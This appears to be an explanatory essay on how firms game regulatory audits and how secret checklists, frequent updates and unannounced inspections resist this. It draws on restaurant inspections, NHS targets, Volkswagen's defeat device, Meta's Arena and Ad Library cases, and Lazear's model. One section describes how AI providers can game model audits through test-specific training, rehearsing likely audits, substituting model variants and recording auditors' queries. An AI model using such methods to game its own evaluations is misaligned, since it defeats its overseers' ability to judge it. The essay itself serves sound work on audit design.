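# Private checklists, frequent updates and unannounced inspections as defences against gaming regulatory audits

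## What a regulatory audit checks, and three ways to make it harder to game

A regulatory audit is a formal examination of whether a firm complies with a rule. Public inspectors and private auditors examine restaurants, hospitals, factories and company accounts this way, and many researchers and legislators want similar audits of companies that build artificial intelligence. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues) quotes the engineering body IEEE, which defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, documented process" of obtaining records and other information and assessing them objectively against specified requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the purpose is to assure other people that a firm's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

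An auditor sees only part of what a firm does, and only on some days. A firm that knows which part and which days can concentrate its effort on those and do less elsewhere. Gaming an audit means acting to pass it without achieving the purpose of the rule being audited. Regulators commonly defend against this by keeping the details of the check private, changing them often, or arriving without notice.

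### The parts of an audit

Restaurant hygiene in England is a familiar example. The harm to prevent is food poisoning. The standard, meaning the published statement of what a firm must achieve, is food law, which requires businesses to serve food that is safe to eat. An officer cannot watch every meal being prepared, so they look at things that usually go along with safe food. These make up the checklist, meaning the items, questions or measurements an auditor uses to decide whether a firm meets the standard. According to Cumberland Council's *Food inspections*, the officer talks to staff, looks at how the kitchen stores, cooks, reheats and cools food, goes through recipes and temperature records, and takes swabs if necessary.

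The auditor here is a local council officer. The result is a rating from 0 ("urgent improvement is required") to 5 (very good), which the Food Standards Agency, the national regulator, intends as a guide for customers. Businesses can also face heavier penalties than a low rating. Hart District Council's *Food safety for businesses* says that officers first try to settle problems informally, but where they see a risk to public health they can serve a legal notice, prosecute or, in extreme cases, close the business.

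Auditors can rarely apply a standard without a checklist, for reasons Guha and colleagues explain. If a rule requires only that hiring software "does not discriminate", different auditors will read it in very different ways. Naming one measure of fairness in the rule will make auditors agree with one another, but software that is biased in some other way may then pass. New York City ran into the first difficulty with its law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias. The city twice put off enforcement after receiving many comments and requests for clarification. Its final rule, issued in April 2023, named the measures, including a ratio comparing how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and ethnic groups. This made the audit workable, but every vendor also learned which measures would matter.

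Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, divide the auditor's work into three steps: developing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. Information can reach the firm at each step. Someone who helped to develop the audit may pass on the checklist, collecting evidence requires a date and often an appointment, and a firm may learn the pass mark from earlier results. It therefore matters who the auditor is. Guha and colleagues distinguish first-party audits by a firm's own employees, second-party audits by a customer and third-party audits by someone independent. An internal audit team can surprise a department, but it can hardly keep secrets from the management that employs it. The defences discussed here apply mainly to third-party audits.

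### Passing the check without meeting the standard

Bradford Council's *Food hygiene inspections* tells businesses that the officer will want to see a written food safety system, which must be "fully completed" and "in daily use". An officer can confirm that the system is fully completed by reading it, but daily use is much harder to confirm because it depends on what happened on days when no officer was there.

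Suppose a restaurant owner has read this and wants a good rating at the least expense. He buys a template for the written system and fills in every box. On Sunday evenings a cook enters a week of plausible fridge temperatures in the log without opening the fridge. The staff learn the answers to officers' usual questions. A large pot of chicken stock still cools on the counter overnight, because the kitchen has no quick way to chill it and the owner doesn't want to pay for one. If the officer comes at noon, the stock is back in the fridge and the log is complete, so the restaurant may well get its 5 even though its customers are no safer than before.

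The owner gamed the audit in three ways. He improved the items on the checklist and neglected the rest, relied on the kitchen looking different at noon than at midnight, and had the cook invent records. An officer can partly guard against invented records by putting her own thermometer in the fridge and comparing its reading with them. The other two tricks involve no false statement, which makes them harder to punish and probably easier for the owner to excuse to himself.

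A firm games an audit when it aims at the result and leaves the underlying hazard unchanged. Brundage and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's Law, the observation that once a measure becomes a target for compliance, people optimise the measure rather than the outcome it was meant to track. Meeting a checklist on purpose is not in itself gaming. If the owner learns that officers check fridge temperatures and buys a better fridge, the checklist has worked. It is also not gaming if a kitchen satisfies every item in good faith and still makes people ill because the checklist left something out.

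A little arithmetic shows where a regulator can intervene. Let C be the cost of really meeting the standard, G the cost of gaming the audit, P the penalty for gaming and q the chance that the auditor catches it. A firm that cares only about money will game the audit when

G + qP < C.

Raising the penalty P helps only if q is above zero. If the auditor cannot tell that the log is made up, a fine of a million pounds deters no more than a fine of ten. The three defences change the other terms by making gaming more expensive or more likely to be detected, until honest compliance costs less.

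### What the auditor checks, which version, and when

A firm may know what is on the checklist, which version is in force, and when the visit will happen. A regulator can withhold one of these while revealing the others.

Keeping the checklist private leaves the firm with only the published standard to work from. The standard stays public because a firm can't fairly be held to a rule that nobody has told it. The auditor withholds only the items by which she will judge compliance, or her choice of items from a longer list. An owner who knows that she will swab two surfaces out of thirty, but not which two, has to clean all thirty or risk failing. Privacy raises G because the firm must prepare for everything the auditor might plausibly check, and at some point that is the same as complying. The defence weakens with each audit, because the firm's staff can watch what the auditor checks and write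 it down.

Updating the checklist deals with that leak, because what a firm learnt about last year's version is then of little value. If the regulator publishes the new items, the firm can prepare for them, but it has to incur G again after each change. If the regulator changes the checklist quietly, the firm may not even know that its preparation is out of date. In either case the new items must differ in substance from the old, since a cook can fill in a redesigned temperature log on Sunday just as easily as the original. Brundage and colleagues propose that AI audits keep durable goals (the standard, in the terms used here) while the practices (the checklist) evolve, partly because the technology changes within months and conventional standards take years to revise.

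A regulator can also keep the date of an inspection secret. The notice period is the time between when a firm learns of an inspection and when it starts. For an unannounced inspection it is zero, because the firm does not learn the date before the inspectors arrive. English food officers largely work this way. Folkestone & Hythe District Council's *Food hygiene inspections* states that an officer may enter at any reasonable time and will usually come without an appointment. As the Food Standards Agency explains, the rating depends on what the officer finds that day. Customers, however, read it as a guide to every other day. If a restaurant had a week's warning, it could prepare for the inspection and earn a rating much better than its usual hygiene would justify.

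Unannounced inspections help mainly with problems that a firm can fix during a notice period and would let return afterwards, such as a dirty floor or a missing member of staff. A rotten drain takes months to replace, so the officer will find it even if the visit is announced. Surprise also does little about a deception that the firm keeps up all year. The owner whose cook invents the temperatures every Sunday has a complete log whenever the officer arrives. Unannounced visits can also be fairly predictable. Hart District Council's inspection intervals run from six months for high-risk businesses to 36 months for low-risk ones, so a café in the lowest-risk category that was inspected last month can reasonably expect no visit for a while, unless a customer complains.

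English councils describe the checklist on their websites but keep the inspection date secret. A regulator could instead announce the date and hide the questions, as schools do with examinations. The better choice depends on what the firm can change and how quickly. Hiding the date makes sense for kitchens because they get dirty again after being cleaned. Schools can announce an examination date as long as they hide the questions, because a pupil who has learnt the syllabus will still know most of it the next day.

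### Auditing a company and testing a model

An audit of an AI company can examine the company or what it has built. Stein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of audit. Governance audits mostly review documents on how a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility and prepares for emergencies. Security audits examine how well it protects its software and data from intruders, and model audits examine the AI model. Governance and security audits are much like a kitchen inspection, because they involve staff, buildings, records and habits, and people may behave differently on the day of the visit.

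In a model test, testers give the model inputs and judge its outputs. One common form is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Stein and colleagues mention one that covers 57 tasks, from mathematics to history and law. In adversarial testing, testers try to provoke the model into producing something it should refuse, such as instructions for a cyberattack. Outside testers usually have black-box access, which means they can send questions and read answers but cannot see the computation in between.

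An auditor learns little about a company from a good test result alone. Brundage and colleagues point out that an AI company generally has many models and variants, some of them used only internally and with wider permissions than the public product, and that an auditor may test the best-behaved one. They add that a model can become more dangerous when the company loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool. They therefore want auditors to focus mainly on the company as a whole, and to verify that the system they test matches the one in use. But a company with exemplary paperwork may still have built a model that misbehaves, so an auditor needs evidence about both the company and the model. A provider, the company that builds or serves the model, can game either kind of evidence.

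Knowing how AI models are trained helps explain how a test of them can be gamed. A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, together with a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training program sets these numbers by giving the model an example, comparing its output with the desired one, and adjusting the numbers slightly to bring the two closer, repeating this an enormous number of times. Language models are first trained to predict missing words, and, as *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out, the text supplies both the exercise and the answer. Later rounds adjust the resulting model towards particular behaviour, such as answering politely or solving programming problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from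 scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, and finds that improvements have come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use. A small further round aimed at one kind of question can cost very little by comparison.

A provider can train a model on more or less any behaviour that someone can score, and a model test is a set of scored behaviours. A provider that knows the questions, or can guess their general type, can therefore train on them. If the model then does better in the audit but doesn't improve in the same way in ordinary use, the training was test-specific. An auditor can't tell from the test score alone whether this has happened or whether training has made the model safer everywhere.

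A model can also be tested far more than a kitchen can. Answering a question does not ordinarily change the model's weights, each new conversation can start from the same state, and many copies can run at once. An auditor can put thousands of questions to a model in the time a food officer needs for one restaurant, and can ask the same question in fifty different wordings to see whether the answer changes. This is an advantage over other kinds of inspection, but the provider has it too. It can rehearse a likely audit thousands of times, find where the model fails, train it on those failures and rehearse again, all before the auditor sends any questions. The auditor's questions also normally run on the provider's computers, where the provider could record them to prepare for the next audit.

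All this undermines the reasoning that worked for the restaurant. Private questions may not stay private after their first use, and a model may need only one more round of training to pass a new version of the test. Unannounced inspections can still deny a company the warning it would need to rearrange its staff and records or change which version of the model it runs. But the model itself needs no warning, because the effects of training stay in its numbers until someone changes them. The question is which of the three defences still works when the audited thing can itself be trained to pass, and what inspectors would have to examine instead where the defences fail.

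## How firms fit their behaviour to a test they know

Large organisations have passed official checks without achieving what the checks were meant to ensure. Some did only what the auditor measured. Others gave the tester a different product from the one their customers got, or worked out an unpublished test from the tester's behaviour. Each method depends on different knowledge, so a defence against one may not prevent another.

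### Doing only what the auditor measures

Between 2001 and 2005 the British government published a yearly rating, from zero to three stars, for the National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulance services and local care. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the ratings as naming and shaming. *What's measured is what matters* (2006), a longer study by Bevan and Hood of the same system, explains that officials combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, with a small group of "key targets" at its centre. A manager whose trust scored badly risked public embarrassment and dismissal. The targets were public, so managers knew exactly what to work on.

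The reported figures improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By spring 2004, 5.3 per cent did. Since 1996, ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. Once the government made this a key target for the star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they offer a rough comparison. In March 2003, according to the official figures, almost nobody in England had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In the other three countries, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of people on waiting lists had.

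Some of the improvement came at the expense of patients whom the targets didn't cover. One large hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Staff incident reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. There were strong allegations that ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people in eight minutes. Doctors also reported that hospitals brought in extra A&E staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring waiting times.

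Other trusts met the wording of a target in ways its designers can't have intended. Some hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Those ambulances couldn't answer other emergencies while they waited. Another target required a bed within 12 hours for anyone admitted as an emergency, so staff put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

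Some trusts changed the records. Ambulance response times normally form a fairly smooth curve, with fewer calls at each longer time. At some services the curve had a spike at eight minutes and a shortage of calls immediately after, which strongly suggests that somebody had rewritten slightly late arrivals as punctual ones. Inspectors found evidence of such changes in a third of ambulance trusts. Auditors who made spot checks of waiting lists at 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

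Bevan and Hood conclude that gaming was significant but that nobody knows how far it offset the overall improvement. In 2004–05 trusts reported that 96 per cent of A&E patients had spent less than four hours there, but in a survey only 77 per cent of patients said they had. Gaming need not explain the whole gap, because patients may misjudge a wait and many hospitals had poor systems for recording it. Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of the figures, many of which came from the trusts being rated. Evidence of gaming emerged mostly by chance, from particular inquiries, which put the share of trusts involved at between 7 and 33 per cent.

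Bevan and Hood's explanation starts from the gap between what matters and what officials can measure. Some important things have good measures, others have only rough indicators that should prompt further questions, and many have none. A government that manages by targets assumes that the measured part can stand for the whole, or that few managers will exploit the difference. The second assumption may become less true over time. Bevan and Hood suggest that some honest managers start gaming the targets after they see neighbours score better by doing so.

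Bevan and Hood propose making assessment "transparent in process and in retrospect but not in real time". A government would publish how it chooses what to measure, and afterwards publish what it measured, but managers would not know the particulars while they could still adjust to them. Speed cameras work a little like this, since drivers may know where the cameras are but not which are switched on or what exact speed triggers them. Bevan and Hood also recommend random visits and a proper audit of the data. They think very specific targets need some uncertainty, but that secrecy about timing matters less for broad standards because an organisation can do little with the warning.

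Bevan and Hood's most extreme example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. The official inquiry recommended statistical monitoring of deaths among doctors' patients, and a test on old records showed that such monitoring would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have done so if the threshold had been public, because Shipman seems to have been able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. He could probably have kept the number of deaths below a threshold he knew. Bevan and Hood report no trial of their proposal and base their case for it on how people behaved under the published targets.

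### Showing the tester something customers do not get

The eye hospital actually saw its new patients sooner. Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States, by contrast, met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a common air pollutant, in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

In a laboratory emissions test, the car's driven wheels turn on the rollers of a chassis dynamometer while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments sample the exhaust. The fixed schedule makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. The wheels turn while nobody steers, and the speed rises and falls at known moments in a pattern that an ordinary journey would hardly ever reproduce. A modern car already measures its speed and much else to run the engine, so a programmer who knows the schedule can have the car's software look for it.

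The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) states in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software designed to detect an emissions test and turn on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device".

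More laboratory testing would probably not have caught this. The EPA tested a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory, and neither those tests nor the checks it required of manufacturers had pointed to a problem. The discovery came after the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure how much European diesel cars emitted on American roads. Slides by the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019), put the award at about $69,000, roughly a third of what the engineers had proposed, and say that serendipity "played a major role".

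Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) describe how the team put a portable measuring system in each of three diesel cars, a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them over planned routes that represented typical conditions around Californian cities. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the three were also tested on rollers at the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's air regulator, which allowed a comparison of the same car in the laboratory and on the road.

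WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that, on the road, one of the Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The study didn't identify the software responsible, which regulators did only in September 2015. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* recounts that after the EPA and the Californian regulator demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings, intended to run only during certification testing.

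The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September 2015, and both it and the California Air Resources Board had opened investigations, according to the Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The notice covered about 482,000 cars from model years 2009 to 2015, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). A week later the EPA told manufacturers that it might add tests for defeat devices. An unannounced test on the same rollers with the same driving schedule would have found nothing, because the cheating did not depend on advance notice. The road test worked because testers drove the car much as an owner would.

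### Choosing which AI model the tester sees

A company that makes AI models doesn't even need software that recognises a test if it can choose which model to send. The best-known case involves Chatbot Arena, a public website also known as LMArena. A visitor types in a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of such votes into a ranking by a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model i a strength π<sub>i</sub>, such that the chance of i beating j is

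π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>),

and picks the strengths that best fit the votes. The Arena is not a regulator, but developers and journalists take its ranking seriously, which gives companies a good reason to do well on it.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of downloadable models. Its launch announcement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena for an "experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, which was not the version people could download. After users complained, the Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was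 "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the downloadable version to the ranking. That version ranked 32nd, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta was partly open about the entry, which had the word "Experimental" in its name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta told the press that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports. LeCun was leaving on bad terms,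 but his account of the Arena entry agrees with what the Arena found.

Meta had also tried other models besides the experimental one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected Arena comparisons from January to March 2025 and traced unnamed models to their makers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 (43 including those on the site's separate ranking for images), ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A company could see how each variant scored and publish only one of the scores. According to the paper's conference abstract, which doesn't name the company, it tested 27 private variants and then made one model public in second place.

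Testing many variants and publishing the best raises the score even when all of them are equally good. Each measured score is the model's true strength plus some luck in which questions came up and who voted. If a company measures N variants and keeps the highest score, then

E[max(s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub>)] > E[s<sub>k</sub>],

where s<sub>k</sub> is the measured score of variant k and E means the average over many repetitions. Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself by entering two identical copies of one of their own models. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' or laboratories' models between them in the ranking. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

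The Arena disputes much of this. Its staff point out in *Our response* that the margins of error around the two identical copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That's true, but a company exploits this noise when it picks the best of many scores. If the published margins are the usual 95 per cent intervals, each copy's score has a standard error of about 11 points. For 27 identical variants with independent errors of that size, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors, or some 22 points, above the true value. More votes shrink both the error and the company's advantage.

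The Arena makes the same point, estimating a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls towards zero as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger but inconsistent gains. Their summary reports about 100 points from ten variants, while the fuller account reports about 50 points from twenty. The Arena objects that such figures depend on how much Singh and colleagues let the simulated models vary. Since the true spread among Meta's variants isn't public, the simulations can't show how much Meta gained.

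A company may also gain because its variants really differ, and collecting more votes does not reduce this part of the gain. The Arena considers it a benefit, since a good test should help a company find its best model. That argument holds if visitors' votes are a fair guide to how useful a model is. If visitors vote partly for length and emoticons, the company has found the variant that suits the voters, and it may give customers a different one.

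The two sides also disagree about fairness. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. The Arena says any company may do so if there is capacity, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. For companies that test more than ten models in parallel, it has promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes have come in after release. Willison was disappointed with the Arena's first reply because it left out the unpublished scores. He thinks letting companies discard them encourages gaming and hides useful information about how well those companies build models.

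### Learning an unpublished test by watching the tester

The star-rating targets, the laboratory schedule and the Arena's voting system were all public. A firm can also discover an unpublished test, especially if the tester uses the firm's own equipment.

In December 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent advertising on Facebook and Instagram (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about advertisements for fake investments, many with invented celebrity endorsements. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8 per cent of revenue. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that is up to $7.9 billion a year.

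Meta runs the Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements that anyone can search by keyword. Staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using such searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. Nobody had announced this test, but Meta could see what people searched for in the library. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users most often entered to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, both from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. They soon reported finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of the exercise. A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule.

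According to the documents, staff were managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, meaning how common scams appeared to be. The stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Meta then used the method in other countries, with a keyword list for each "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Staff also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, and any advertisement appearing in a new search went through the company's fraud checks again. Managers considered removing the keyword search but decided against it because they feared how regulators would react.

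Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that there is nothing misleading about removing scam advertisements. He said the company deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater" and said the library now showed Meta trying to give itself a good grade.

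Stone is right that a deleted scam can no longer cheat anybody. But the regulators were using a small sample to judge the whole, and the sample stopped being fair when Meta gave it special attention. Suppose a country has 10,000 active scam advertisements and the regulators' usual searches find 500 of them. If Meta's staff delete those 500, the true number falls by 5 per cent, but a regulator who repeats the searches sees a fall of 100 per cent. A regulator could check for this by using new search terms or by examining a random sample of advertisements.

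Companies can similarly see some of the test in advance on the Chatbot Arena, even though visitors to the site write new questions every day. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every question that visitors put to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Visitors also repeat one another's questions. Of those Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent reappeared word for word in January 2025.

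To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training material, which was zero, 30 or 70 per cent. They then compared each copy with a rival model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from the Arena, with another AI model judging the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Comparisons won on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
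|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies got much better at Arena questions but no better at the separate knowledge test, as one would expect from test-specific training. Arena objects that the result doesn't carry over to the live site, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with no human voters. This is a fair objection to the size of the gain. The copies may also have improved at ordinary conversation, which a single knowledge test can't rule out. Singh and colleagues showed that a company in Google's or OpenAI's position would have something to gain from training on the data it received, but not that either company had done so.

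### What a firm needs to know for each route

A firm can limit its work to what an auditor measures only if it knows the checklist early enough to move staff and money. The English trusts knew theirs in time to do this. Hiding the details until after the assessment, as Bevan and Hood suggest, would have made it harder for a hospital to decide which patients it could neglect without penalty.

Volkswagen needed to know which conditions the car could detect during an emissions test, and knowing the test date would not have helped. Meta could score well on the Arena with an experimental version of Maverick because Meta chose which model to submit. An auditor can prevent such a substitution by getting the product from the same place customers do, even if the test is fully public. To game regulators' searches of its Ad Library, Meta needed to know only what they were likely to search for.

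Sometimes a regulator wants a firm to aim at the test. A patient who gets an operation after six months instead of eighteen is better off even if the manager cared only about the star rating. Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's research, has no doubt that the targets worked in England, because managers concentrated on waiting times and these fell sharply. He may well be right about waiting times, but the patients who lost their sight were harmed because the target covered new appointments but not follow-ups.

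Taiwan's regulators announced that Meta must verify every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement. According to Carrier Management, Meta's staff calculated that the fines for ignoring this would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. The government also scanned advertisements with its own software and gave citizens a way to report fraud, so it did not depend on searching Meta's ad library. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam advertisements fell by 96 per cent over the past year. Verification was only one of several measures, and Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that it produced an immediate fall of at most 29 per cent. Those tests also found that Meta's systems sent many of the blocked advertisements to users in other countries, where Taiwan's rule did not apply.

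## When hiding the criteria makes firms comply more

Bevan and Hood expected that if hospital managers couldn't tell which patients would count towards the rating, they would look after all of them. But managers might reason that inspectors are unlikely to notice any one failing, and do less than they did under the published targets. Economists have worked out when each response is in a manager's interest.

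### Patrols on a long road

Lazear (2006) developed the basic model in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* to study whether pupils learn more if their teachers tell them what will be in an exam. He approached the problem through speeding drivers. Suppose a road is n miles long and the police can patrol m of those miles. A driver who speeds past a patrol pays a fine K. Speeding along one mile saves him time worth V, and he weighs only that gain against the fines.

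If the police keep their positions secret, each mile has the same chance, m/n, of containing a patrol. The expected fine for speeding along a mile, meaning the average over many such trips, is K × m/n. The driver therefore obeys the limit on the whole road if

K × m/n > V,

and speeds on the whole road if the inequality runs the other way. If the police announce their positions, he is certain to pay K for speeding on the m patrolled miles and certain to pay nothing elsewhere. As long as K is greater than V, he slows down for those m miles and speeds on all the others.

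The police should therefore keep quiet when K × m/n is greater than V, because drivers will then obey on n miles instead of m. When V is greater than K × m/n but less than K, drivers will ignore the limit if the police keep quiet, so the police should announce where they are. When V is greater than K, drivers will speed even past a patrol car they can see, so neither policy helps.

Pupils who find the material very hard may learn nothing for an unpredictable exam, but they will learn ten spelling words if the teacher says which ten. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, an earlier and longer version of the argument, therefore rejects as incorrect the view, often held by teachers, that a good exam is an unpredictable one. The same arithmetic applies to a regulatory audit if n is the number of requirements in the standard, m the number the auditor can check, K the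 penalty for each breach she finds and V the firm's cost of meeting one requirement.

### A hundred requirements and twenty checks

Suppose a standard has 100 requirements, an auditor can check 20 of them, and the penalty is 10 for each breach she finds. If she keeps her list secret, the chance that she checks any given requirement is one in five, so the expected penalty for ignoring it is 2.

Suppose each requirement costs the firm 1 to meet. With a secret list, the firm meets all 100, because 1 is less than the average penalty of 2 for skipping a requirement. With a published list, it meets only the 20 listed. If each requirement costs 3, the firm facing a secret list meets none, because the average total penalty of 200 is less than the 300 it would spend on complying. With a published list, the firm still meets the 20 listed, because 3 is less than the certain penalty of 10.

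The auditor can't tell from the pass rate how well the standard is working. A firm that knows the list passes all 20 checks while meeting only a fifth of the standard. A firm with low costs that doesn't know the list also passes all 20, but meets the whole standard. If the regulator published a secret list, firms with high costs would go from failing every check to passing them all, and the improvement would be real but limited to those 20 requirements.

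To make secrecy work at a cost of 3, the regulator can raise the penalty or pay for more checks. With 20 checks, the penalty must exceed 15, because a fifth of 15 is 3. With a penalty of 10, the auditor must check more than 30 requirements. In general, the number of checks must exceed Vn/K, so doubling the penalty K halves the number needed. Lazear finds that an auditor can keep its choice of requirements secret when checking is cheap enough to do a lot of it, but should announce which ones it will check if it can afford only a few.

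Lazear briefly mentions that higher penalties lead people to put more effort into finding out what the examiner will check. If each requirement costs 3 to meet and the penalty for each failure is 10, a firm that learns the secret list saves 140, because it spends 60 on the 20 listed requirements instead of paying 200 in penalties. If the regulator raises the penalty to 16, a firm that doesn't know the list spends 300 on complying with everything, and learning the list would save it 240. A regulator who relies on heavy penalties to make secrecy work therefore also has to guard the list better.

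### Announcing a larger pool

A regulator can publish a pool of requirements that might be checked but keep secret which ones the auditor will check. If the pool contains s requirements, the expected penalty for ignoring one of them is 20 × 10/s, or 200/s. This exceeds the compliance cost of 3 as long as s is no more than 66. With a pool of 66, the firm meets all 66 requirements, compared with 20 under the published list and none under complete secrecy.

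The 20 checks amount to 200 units of expected penalty, which the regulator spreads over as many requirements as they will cover. Spreading them over all 100 requirements puts an expected penalty of 2 on each, so firms comply with all of them if each costs 1 to meet and with none if each costs 3. When every requirement costs the same, publishing exactly the 20 items that the auditor will check is the best policy only if that cost is close to the penalty of 10.

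Some requirements are cheap to meet and others expensive, so either full disclosure or full secrecy can be the best choice. Lazear works through two cases with 100 items of knowledge, ten exam questions and a penalty of 0.5 for each wrong answer. The effort of learning an item, measured on the same scale as the penalty, ranges from 0 to 1. Where most items take effort close to 1, his formulas imply that pupils learn an average of 2.5 items if the teacher announces the questions and only 0.25 if she doesn't. Where most take effort close to 0, pupils learn 7.5 items if she announces the questions and 9.75 if she keeps them secret. Secrecy gives pupils a reason to learn more items, but a weaker reason to learn each one because it is less likely to be tested. It therefore increases learning only when enough items take so little effort that the weaker reason suffices.

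Lazear uses this to explain why teachers give young children exact word lists but may tell graduate students only the general subject of an exam. He also expects secrecy to work better with teachers who like teaching, since even a small penalty will make them cover most of the syllabus. By the same reasoning, a regulator might give struggling firms a short, definite checklist and hide the criteria from firms that already meet most of the standard.

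A regulator who knows which requirements are expensive can increase compliance further. Suppose 70 of the 100 requirements cost the firm 1 each to meet and the other 30 cost 3 each. If the list is completely secret, the firm meets only the 70 cheap ones. If the regulator instead announces that it will check ten expensive requirements and ten cheap ones, without saying which, the expected penalty is about 3.3 for ignoring an expensive requirement and 1.4 for ignoring a cheap one. Each exceeds the cost of complying, so the firm meets all 100. Lazear notes that an examiner could in principle give every item its own chance of being on the test, and he advises teachers to tell pupils when difficult material is likely to come up.

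### When the firm can fake an item

In Lazear's model, a driver who passes a patrol at the legal speed is obeying the limit, and a pupil who answers correctly knows the answer. Firms under audit can often fake an item instead, as the restaurant owner did with his temperature log. Lazear doesn't consider faking, so what follows extends his model and is not one of his results.

Now suppose, with the same numbers, that a firm can fake any requirement for 0.5 once it knows that the auditor will check it. With a published list, the firm fakes all 20 items for a total of 10 and gets a perfect score without meeting any of them, whether honest compliance costs 1 or 3. With a secret list, the firm doesn't know which items to fake, so it behaves as before, meeting 100 requirements if compliance costs 1 and none if it costs 3. The published list no longer secures any compliance from firms with high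 costs, which was its one advantage over secrecy.

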